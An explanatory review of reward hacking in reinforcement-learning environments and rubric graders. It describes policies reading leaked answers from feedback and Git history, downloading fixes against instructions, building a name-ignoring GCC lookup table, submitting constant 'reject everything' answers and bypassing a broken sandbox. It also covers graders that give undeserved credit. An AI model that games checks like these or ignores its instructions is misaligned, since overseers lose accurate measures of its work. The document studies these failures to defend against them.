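The categories overlap, and each count is the number of environments with that fault, not how much reward the fault affected. The first six rows describe ways to earn undeserved reward. Most of the other rows describe faults that denied the policy reward it had earned or ended its session early.

### Answers in the feedback

An environment sends text back to the policy after each action, and often after a failed submission so that the policy can try again. In 60 environments, this text contained some form of the reference answer. For example, SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of repair tasks, returned the name and result of every hidden test after a failed submission. Tests are often named for the case they check, so the policy could learn which cases to handle without working them out from the issue.

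In other environments, the code that converted results into text for the policy included developer-only fields, or the policy could read error messages that contained the answer. The scoring function may be flawless in all these cases, so a reviewer would have to trace its result through the rest of the program and see what reaches the policy to find the leak.

Zarov and colleagues changed the feedback to report only correctness, scores and counts. Even knowing only whether an answer is correct reveals information if the policy can keep submitting. On a multiple-choice question with four options, for example, it can try each one. They therefore added a latch to 48 environments so that repeat submissions are not graded.

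### Answers in the files

Developers usually build a repair task by copying a project's whole repository and using Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, to reset it to its state before the repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that Git stores every saved version as a set of objects, and that a reset moves a pointer to an older version without deleting the newer objects. The repair therefore stays on the disk, where a policy able to use Git can read it.

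Zarov and colleagues found this fault in two public collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE. SWE-smith had a different fault. Its environment added each task's bug as an unsaved change, so one standard command displayed the bug and another undid it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, measured how often such copying earned a reward. They trained 27-billion-parameter models on several kinds of task, including CodeWorld, in which the policy builds a feature from a written specification and must pass every required test. In one early run, the policy recovered existing code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts, but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Rollouts with recovered code were thus about five times as likely to earn a reward as those without it.

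The larger percentage matters more for training. CodeWorld's tasks were also hard. The screening model failed all eight trial attempts at about 83% of them, so a rollout that copies may often be the only success in its group.

The copied code came from places that someone reviewing the tests would have no reason to check. Building a Python project can leave a second copy of its code in "build/lib", and installing it can leave more in package archives and caches. Zhang and colleagues removed these copies and the parts of the Git history that contained fixes. They also restored protected test files before grading, in case the policy had changed them.

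*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes similar leaks and a longer list of countermeasures. Xiaomi deleted build logs, leftover patches and compiled files, cleaned caches outside the repository, and kept the Git history only up to the starting version. It also restricted network access. In one rollout, the task was to repair the testing tool pytest, and the policy installed a newer release and read the repaired code. Downloading packages is a normal part of programming, so a reviewer could easily regard it as harmless.

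Xiaomi told the policy not to retrieve existing solutions, but instructions alone are weak protection. *AuraForge* (2026) describes a test of 26 combinations of model and agent software in environments that left the history and the network open. The prompt forbade retrieving the reference solution, yet the agents did so in 16% of 5,174 runs, and in up to 40% of one model's runs.

Papers differ on how much Git history to delete. *AuraForge* removed all of it. *One to More, More to One* (2026) recommends keeping the version labels that precede the task, because some projects read their version number from Git and fail to build without it.

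### Files the policy can change

A correct checker also needs trustworthy tools and inputs. General Reasoning's agents had administrator access inside their sandbox, the isolated system they worked in, and could rewrite almost any file there. Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read the reward from a file the policy could have written. They also found a proof checker that checked that each definition kept its type but not that it kept its content, so a policy could have changed what a term meant and proved an easier theorem.

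They considered verifying the checking tools with a fingerprint of each file, but rejected this as circular because tools in the same sandbox would compute the fingerprints. Instead, they kept reference answers on a separate server, copied hidden tests in only at grading time, and had the server compare a list of important files with one from the start of the session. The comparison uses the time the system last recorded a change to each file, which these agents had no permission to falsify.

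The tools that produce the list still run inside the sandbox, so an agent could hide its changes by replacing several of these tools in a coordinated way. Zarov and colleagues had not seen this happen. *One to More, More to One* avoids much of the problem by extracting the agent's patch, applying it in a fresh sandbox and running the tests there.

### Blocked routes and new ones

After General Reasoning removed later versions from the Git history of OpenSWE's tasks, its agents began to download the solutions. In one audit, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the original fix from GitHub. These sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42, and accounted for about 87% of the total reward.

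Some tasks need to download packages or models, so the company could not disconnect every sandbox. It routed requests through a server outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each one by site, address and type. The rules have to fit the task. For example, the public service that supplies packages for the programming language Go also supplies any later version of the project under repair, so a reviewer who approved "access to the standard Go packages" would also have approved access to the repaired code.

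Gui tested what happens when every route to the answer is closed. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with no network access and no later versions in the repository's history. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, typically searching the history first, then Git's internal storage, and then the rest of the disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged behaviour was inspecting installed packages during a task about a faulty build. Gui considers this ordinary engineering.

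Some of the other flagged commands also have innocent uses, such as listing the installed libraries. Gui attributes the searching to earlier training in environments that leaked answers. That explanation fits the evidence from *MACO-RL*, but Gui did not train any models to test it.

The clean result for Opus 4.8 doesn't carry over to other environments. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the coding-tool company Cursor audited the model's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Its score fell sharply when Cursor closed off the Git history and restricted internet access. The two tests used different tasks and agent software, so it is unclear why the model behaved so differently.

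A policy may also remember answers from pretraining, and no change to the files or network can remove them. In a cricket-betting environment, General Reasoning's agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by a well-calibrated market. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the agents remembering real results. In a catastrophe-insurance simulator, they altered the historical storms so that a policy could not recognise the season.

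### The compiler that looked up its outputs

In another of General Reasoning's tasks, the agents had to write a compiler for the programming language C, a program that translates C code into a form that a computer can run. The sandbox contained the test programs, so that the agents could practise on them, and GCC, a standard C compiler, because the new compiler needed it for the last steps of the translation.

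The designers had foreseen that an agent might store the expected outputs in a table, so they graded each compiler again on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing. Helff and colleagues had successfully used renaming to catch answers that only listed the labels of trains.

Renaming failed in this case because the lookup ignored names. One agent ran GCC on the test programs and stored the results in a table. Before looking up a program, the agent's compiler removed comments and spacing and replaced every name with the same placeholder.

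| Version of a line | What the table used for lookup | Found in the table? |
|---|---|---|
| `int total = 7;` | `int NAME = 7;` | Yes |
| `int x1  =  7;` | `int NAME = 7;` | Yes |
| `int total = (7);` | `int NAME = (7);` | No |

The table recognised all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. If GRPO compared one such rollout with seven honest ones that each scored 289, the average would be about 409. All seven honest compilers would fall below it, so training would make them less likely.

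The checker did apply its rule, and its authors had anticipated this kind of cheating. To predict the failure, a reviewer would have had to notice the standard compiler elsewhere in the sandbox and then think of a table that ignored names. Zarov and colleagues added alterations that change more than the names, such as extra brackets and different ways of writing a number. The table then failed to match 98.6% of the programs. They consider this a partial fix and say the complete one is to use new test programs for every grading.

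### Constant answers and chance-corrected credit

In another task, the agents wrote a graphics driver, which must compile small programs called shaders and reject invalid ones. Rejection was the correct result in 93% of the visible test cases for this step. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from a compile function that rejected everything. The best driver that didn't exploit the tests scored 0.37.

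A task involving an interpreter for WebAssembly, a program format common on the web, had the same weakness. Printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. In both tasks, the reward code correctly compared each result with the expected one, so a reader could have found the fault only by counting the expected results in the data.

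One remedy is Youden's J, a statistic from 1950 for evaluating medical tests:

J = (share of valid cases accepted) + (share of invalid cases rejected) − 1

A program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that accepts everything gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. More generally, if a program accepts a share p of cases regardless of whether they are valid, it rejects a share 1 − p of the invalid ones, so its expected score is p + (1 − p) − 1 = 0.

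If the two shares are multiplied, a random guess that accepts half the cases gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although a constant answer also gets 0. Zarov and colleagues found a multiplied score in a cryptography environment. In a simulation, guessing earned about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial but genuine implementation.

Suppose a suite has 100 shaders, of which 7 are valid and 93 invalid:

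| Driver | Correct results | Shares multiplied | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random (on average) | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Accepts 6 valid and rejects 70 invalid | 76% | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Counting correct results ranks the driver that rejects everything above the one that does some real work, while J ranks them the other way around. J is exactly zero for a driver that always gives the same answer, but for one that guesses at random it is zero only on average. With seven valid cases, a random guesser accepts at least five of them more than one time in five, and its J is then about 0.2 or higher. GRPO would reinforce that lucky rollout, so the suite also needs enough cases of the rarer kind.

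Youden's J applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. In a chemistry task, the policy had to name the ingredients of a molecule, and the score measured how closely they resembled the true ones. Submitting the molecule itself earned 0.67, while genuine attempts that were wrong averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. For scores like this, a designer can set zero at the score a trivial answer earns. Zarov and colleagues also added permanent tests that submit trivial answers, such as an empty output or a constant, and check that each scores about zero. A reviewer can run such tests before training, without understanding the rest of the code.

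### Finding faults from rollouts

Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from the training run. They extracted the tool results, rewards and errors from each session and made four kinds of check:

- They looked for events that should be impossible, such as two final results in one session.
- They measured how many sessions had failed because of software errors.
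- They searched for suspicious commands and text, such as attempts to read the grader's files or download code.
- They examined the scores. Many sessions with exactly the same score usually meant that a constant answer was earning it. They also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did.

They confirmed each finding in the original logs before changing anything. They conclude from this experience that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", and report that many kinds of fault first appeared in rollouts rather than in code review.

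In one case, agents had to write a database server in Rust, and one submitted a Rust program that merely started a server written in Python. The grader was supposed to run submissions in an inner sandbox that would have prevented this. But the sandbox could not start on General Reasoning's system, so the grader ran the program without it and gave no warning. A reviewer reading the code would have seen the protection and had little reason to suspect that it had never worked.

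The audit is weaker evidence that auditing rollouts is generally better than code review. Zarov and colleagues don't count how many faults each method found or describe how thorough the earlier reviews were. Their table covers only faults from the rollout audits. A careful reader could have found some of these, including the hidden test names in the feedback and the 93% of shaders that should fail. The rollout checks would probably also miss a low-scoring exploit that matches no known pattern.

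Before the main training run, Xiaomi used a separate "hack agent" to look for exploits, starting from examples seen in early experiments. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent found many exploits that had not appeared in training. Xiaomi blocked them and ran the agent again until it found no successful exploit in any environment. A model that searches deliberately can therefore find faults that an ordinary policy has not yet used, before they affect the trained model.

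However, when General Reasoning used Xiaomi's coding environment, it found the solution on the repository's main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks, about a fifth. The hack agent did not necessarily miss these solutions, because Xiaomi may have prepared its published tasks differently from the ones in its own run. But a reviewer of the published tasks would still have been wrong to rely on Xiaomi's account of the clean-up.

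Xiaomi also kept auditing rollouts during training, because the policy may discover new shortcuts as it changes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes the same point about evaluations, where a harmless feature can become exploitable as agents improve. A review can therefore go out of date even if the environment doesn't change.

On most of its coding tasks, Xiaomi had a model grader check the rollouts in groups with mixed results for use of leaked answers. If the grader confirmed that a rollout had used one, it set that rollout's reward to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout the run, though this excludes any the grader missed. The tests are still ordinary code, but the final reward now depends partly on a neural network, which a reviewer also has to assess.

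### False alarms from hardening

Each new safeguard can also produce false negatives by rejecting honest work. In 23 of General Reasoning's environments, Zarov and colleagues had to fix checks that blocked legitimate programs, or graders and output limits that hid results.

These errors may also follow a pattern. If a safeguard wrongly blocked programs that take a long time to build, the policy would learn to write programs that build quickly, even if ones that took longer to build were better. Zarov and colleagues warn that false zeros can therefore bias learning as well as adding noise. They made most warnings informational and had the server repeat a suspicious file comparison before blocking anything.

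Designers also have to decide what happens when a safeguard fails. After the problem with the database server, Zarov and colleagues considered refusing to grade any program unless the inner sandbox was working. They rejected this option because an agent could deliberately disable the sandbox, and the session would then end without a grade. They chose to grade the program anyway and record the failure. When their own infrastructure failed, such as when a container would not start, Zhang and colleagues left the affected rollouts out of the update, so that the policy neither lost reward for them nor looked better by comparison.

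## Written rules and rubrics scored by a model

Xiaomi used a model grader to correct rewards that came mainly from tests. When developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests or answer medical questions, they usually have no tests, so the reward depends mostly on a model grader. The grader judges each response against written criteria, and ordinary code turns its judgments into a number.

### Rule-Based Rewards

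Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI method of this kind. OpenAI had used it since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The researchers wanted to rely less on human labels, which go out of date when a safety policy changes. Vague instructions also leave labellers to their own judgment. In one experiment, some labellers favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

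The method starts with two written policies. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy assigns each kind of request a type of response. Requests for criminal advice get a "hard refusal", which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. People who mention harming themselves get a gentler refusal that acknowledges how they feel. Requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to steal a base in baseball, get ordinary help.

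The reward for a response then takes five steps:

1. Researchers break the policies into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology".
2. A model grader reads the response with instructions and examples for each proposition. The method records the probability of "yes", not just the answer.
3. Code multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to fall into each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed.
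4. A linear function multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. Code adds this sum to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

In symbols, the total is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is a probability from step 2 or 3 and each w is its weight. N is 20 for hard refusals, 23 for the gentler ones and 18 for ordinary help.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The written rules determine which response in each pair is better, and the fitting procedure minimises

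L = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

averaged over the pairs. The loss for a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### One refusal with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords. This example uses only four propositions, with invented weights of +1 for an apology, +1 for a refusal, −2 for judgmental language and −4 for disallowed content.

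| Response | Apology | Refusal | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule score | Helpfulness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| The program | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −3.6 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Apology and refusal, then the program "as an example" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

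The helpfulness model alone would prefer either response that contains the program. With the rules added, the brief refusal wins.

Suppose the grader misclassifies the last response as a refusal and misses the program, so it assigns disallowed content a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The rule score rises to 1.4 and the total to 3.4, well above the total for the proper refusal. Training would then teach the policy to apologise and hand over the program, even though no rule or weight has changed.

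### What a reviewer can read and what needs testing

A reviewer of Rule-Based Rewards can read the policies, the propositions, the ranking rules, the grader's instructions and the weights. The weights are hard to interpret on their own because they were fitted to outweigh the scores of one particular helpfulness model, and such scores have no fixed scale. A weight of −4 might be large enough with one model and too small with another.

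The direct way to test a grader is to have it score responses of known quality. Before any reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues measured how often a flawed response outscored the ideal one. With their largest grader, this happened in 0.3% to 1.5% of comparisons, depending on the type of response. With their smallest, which used the same written rules, it happened in 5% to 33%.

The researchers also labelled 518 responses by hand to check how accurately the graders judged individual propositions. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average and the smallest 43.8%. The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 99.6% on threatening language to 82.9% on whether a response gave complete and accurate help, which requires knowledge of the subject. The researchers had used labelled responses from this set to tune the grader's instructions, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

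The main comparison was between three models, one trained for helpfulness only, one with human safety labels added, and one with Rule-Based Rewards. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
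| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, which weights them equally. Rule-Based Rewards scored highest, at 97.1, compared with 95.8 for helpfulness only and 91.7 for human labels. But the model trained on human labels was the safest of the three, so a developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer it.

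The failure of an earlier version of the human-label model is better evidence for written rules. That version refused every safe request in the test. The researchers traced this to the preference data, where only a third of the safe requests came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. They repaired the data by hand before making the comparison. In the rule-based method, one readable rule covers this case, and the reward penalises every needless refusal the policy produces.

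### Safety training after Rule-Based Rewards

For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the written safety policy before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the next change, made for GPT-5. Refusal training had depended too much on how a request sounded. In the paper's example, o3 gave a detailed answer to a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused when a user asked for the same information in plainer words.

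The new reward depends on what the response contains:

r = h × s

Here h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A reviewer can see from the formula that a response with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. The sum in Rule-Based Rewards gives no such guarantee. But the guarantee applies only at zero. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.6 earns 0.6, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.5 earns only 0.5.

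Reward models produce both scores, and the safety model rates how well a response follows the written policy for its subject. The arithmetic is simpler than in Rule-Based Rewards, but a single safety score replaces the long list of propositions, so a reviewer has fewer intermediate judgments to check. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made responses safer when a request could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and that it made the safe responses more helpful.

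### Rubrics for medicine, science and writing

One safety policy can cover thousands of requests, but a good answer about anaemia has to contain different things from one about asthma. For questions like these, developers write a separate rubric for each prompt or have a model write it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. A language model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

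r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. Take a rubric with one criterion of each kind, for a total weight of 2.9. A response that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall earns 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. If it adds a sentence that meets the optional criterion, it earns 0.76.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model whose grader had simply rated responses from 1 to 10. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. The GPQA Diamond result is smaller but more convincing, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, and that score would be inflated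 if the model had learned to write responses that GPT-4o-mini overrates.

The paper calls rubrics a "transparent alternative to opaque reward modeling", but two of its findings count against this description. Separate rubrics did better than a short list of general criteria, and 20,000 rubrics contain at least 140,000 criteria, which nobody is likely to read in full. The best results came from a version in which the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score. A reviewer can't check the weighting in that version by reading code, because the grader's neural network does it.

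Rubrics can also supplement answer checkers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes criteria that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is right. Writing is harder to break into criteria. Mu and colleagues doubted that explicit rules could capture what makes an essay high-quality, and suggested using rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and a reward model trained on human preferences for overall coherence. The reward for the essay's quality would then have the hidden biases of any model trained on such preferences.

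### Graders that give undeserved credit

Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, later examined how policies game such rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two faults. A grader may give credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

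To isolate the grader's errors, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These three judges applied the same rubrics to the same responses and were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated how much of the credit, by weight, on criteria the policy had just begun to receive credit for was rejected by all three judges.

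| | Trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% in medicine, 75.8% in science | 92.1% in both |
| New credit rejected by the panel, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit rejected by the panel, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

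The 83% agreement, which a reviewer might find adequate, covers all verdicts on an untrained model's responses, while the lower rows cover only the credit that training added. By the end of the medical run with the weaker grader, the panel judged about two-thirds of that new credit undeserved. The undeserved share rose similarly for policies two and four times as large.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In another 35%, the grader credited something the response had left unsaid. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim. The proportions were almost the same for both graders, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors. Splitting criteria into single claims might prevent some of these errors,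 but the researchers did not test this.

The panel is an imperfect standard. When compared with about 3,200 human expert judgments in each field, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement, and GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80. Some of the differences in credit between the panel and GPT-OSS-120B may therefore reflect disagreement between equally good graders. The fault in GPT-4o-mini is clearer, because results on a separate test, HealthBench, are consistent with the panel's. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 on HealthBench by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the policy trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316.

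Three outside judges are expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no grader. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its context, then measured the probability it assigned to those responses without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

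### Rubrics that leave things out

The panel then compared the medical policy trained with the stronger grader against the original model on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings show how the trained policy differed from the original.

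| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors and unwanted content. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, since they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. But the way the reward is calculated also supports a link, because each extra fact can raise the score and a false or tedious sentence usually doesn't lower it.

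A stronger grader reduced this damage but didn't remove it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker grader and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly can't enforce criteria the rubric leaves out.

The judges without rubrics did have instructions, which named conciseness and factual correctness and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This affects how much the result proves, because the comparison is partly between two sets of written criteria, one of which penalises what the policy learned to do. It is encouraging for reviewers that somebody could describe the missing requirements in a few sentences, but a grader still has to know medicine to recognise a false medical claim.

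One remedy, described in *RubricArmor* (2026), is to repair defects in rubrics before training starts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left a random subset of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, and found that leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. They scored all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. Dropout makes any one criterion less reliable to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

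### Executable policies and degraded graders

In medicine, nobody can compute a response's true reward, so researchers have to estimate a grader's errors using other graders. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. The task uses access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block a software agent's actions. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to check them all.

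The model in training has to state a decision and name the features responsible. The program finds every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, then calculates

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the named features that belong to one of these sets, and R is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. The exact reward is F1 minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

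In one rollout, the model listed eight features when only three determined the decision. Precision is then 3/8 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the listed features are sufficient would give full marks, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact reward and on seven degraded versions of it. The starting model had an exact reward of 0.73 on policies kept out of training. Two results for the same setting in the table come from two runs.

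| Reward used in training | Its fault | Exact reward after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Coverage (R alone) | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.69 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Noisy reading, 5% | Misreads 5% of features | 0.82 |
| Noisy reading, 15% | Misreads 15% of features | 0.68 and 0.65 |
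| Noisy reading, 30% | Misreads 30% of features | 0.64 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Model grader | A language model reads the explanation | 0.87 |

The sufficiency and coverage checkers were lenient, and the model learned to name more and more features under both. The checkers' scores ended close to 1, while the exact reward fell. Under the decision-only reward, almost every rollout stated the right decision, so all the rollouts in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

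The researchers measured each checker's selection error before training, meaning how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. The error was 50% for the decision-only checker, 21% for sufficiency and 5% or less for coarse categories. After adjusting for steps in which the policy learned nothing, they found that lenient checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones with the same selection error. Their explanation is that a lenient checker's errors reward bad work, which the policy can learn to produce, while a strict checker's errors mostly withhold reward from good work.

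Strict errors can still do serious harm. The noisiest checker scored explanations too low on average, yet it left the model no better than the sufficiency checker did. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study of school maths in which randomly rejecting right answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones. In their own second implementation, lenient errors were again worse, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). The size of the damage did not replicate, as the sufficiency checker reduced exact reward by about 0.22 in the first set of runs but by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later ones. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than any particular ratio.

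The model grader did no measurable harm. It ranked the worse explanation higher in 9% of pairs and tended to score slightly too low. This was only one run, and the task was narrow because the grader only had to identify which features an explanation named. Whether a medical answer "explains the risks clearly" is far easier to misjudge.

### The text and the grader's reading of it

The case for written criteria is that people can dispute and edit them line by line, which they can't do with a network trained on preferences. For example, a doctor who has never programmed can object to one line of a rubric, and a developer can change it the same day. But the training algorithm receives only the grader's verdicts, so the policy learns from the grader's interpretation of the rubric, even where that differs from the text.

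Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, provide the best evidence that a rubric's text affects grades far more than the choice of grader does. They planted security flaws in simulated cloud systems, wrote correct and flawed reports about them, and had three Claude models grade the reports. A report had to pass every check in the rubric. With six hand-written checks, between 96% and 100% of correct reports passed, depending on the grader. With twelve model-written checks, at most 4% passed, mainly because these checks required advice that the task hadn't requested.

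This kind of strictness is easy to miss because it builds up across a list of checks. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good reports, independently of each other, only about 60% of good reports pass all ten (0.95¹⁰), though no single check looks unreasonable. The choice of grading model mattered much more when the grading instructions were vague. When asked to rate reports from 1 to 5, the three models gave the top score to 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct ones.

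However, all three graders came from one company, and no policy was trained on their verdicts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and introduced a known bias by having a second model add 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a certain feature, such as self-praise. Training a small model on health rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

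The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the favoured feature was too rare in the other two combinations' rollouts for the policy to discover it. A bonus of 0.5 is large, and a real grader's bias may be weaker. Still, anyone who reviewed only the rubrics would have approved all these rewards equally.

The two experiments are compatible. Asgari and colleagues graded a fixed set of reports, where clearly written criteria determine most verdicts. But a policy in training gains most where the grader gives more credit than the criteria justify, as happened with GPT-4o-mini. Written criteria are probably the most reviewable reward available for open-ended tasks, but only if the review includes the grader. Reviewers need to keep testing the grader on responses from the policy being trained.

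The text of a rubric may change after a review, because developers often ask a model to improve it. When Asgari and colleagues did this with the hand-written checks, the model added requirements such as advice on repairs, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, the model deleted a check for any other real weakness in the system, describing it as "vague". That rubric had caught every report that omitted a weakness the rubric's author had not foreseen, but after the change it caught between 8% and 25% of them.

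To find out which checks mattered, Asgari and colleagues gave each check credit for failing flawed reports and blame for failing correct ones. When several checks failed the same report, they split the credit or blame equally. Of 186 checks that the model deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had wrongly failed a correct report. The researchers then accepted a revision only if it passed a test based on these scores, and they protected the checks that came from human labels. In nine of ten series of revisions that had previously gone wrong, the rubric stayed within five points of its original quality.

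## How reward code is reviewed in practice

Asgari and colleagues could test each revised rubric on reports whose quality they already knew, but people who review reward code often start with only the code. Reading it is the least expensive way to review it. Reviewers can spend more to run the code on invented answers, have AI agents attack it, or pay engineers to solve the tasks themselves.

### Reading the code

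An early demonstration comes from self-driving cars, where the reward may be a short formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out eight "sanity checks" for such rewards and applies them to 19 publications, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. The checks revealed several recurring design flaws across the publications.

Reviewers can find some faults with arithmetic alone. A hypothetical reward for a driving car gives +1 for each kilometre driven and −50 for each crash. A car that crashes every 60 kilometres earns a net 10 points over that distance, while a parked car earns nothing, so the reward favours dangerous driving over staying parked. Driving scores higher than parking whenever crashes are more than 50 kilometres apart, so a reviewer can tell without a simulator that the penalty is too small.

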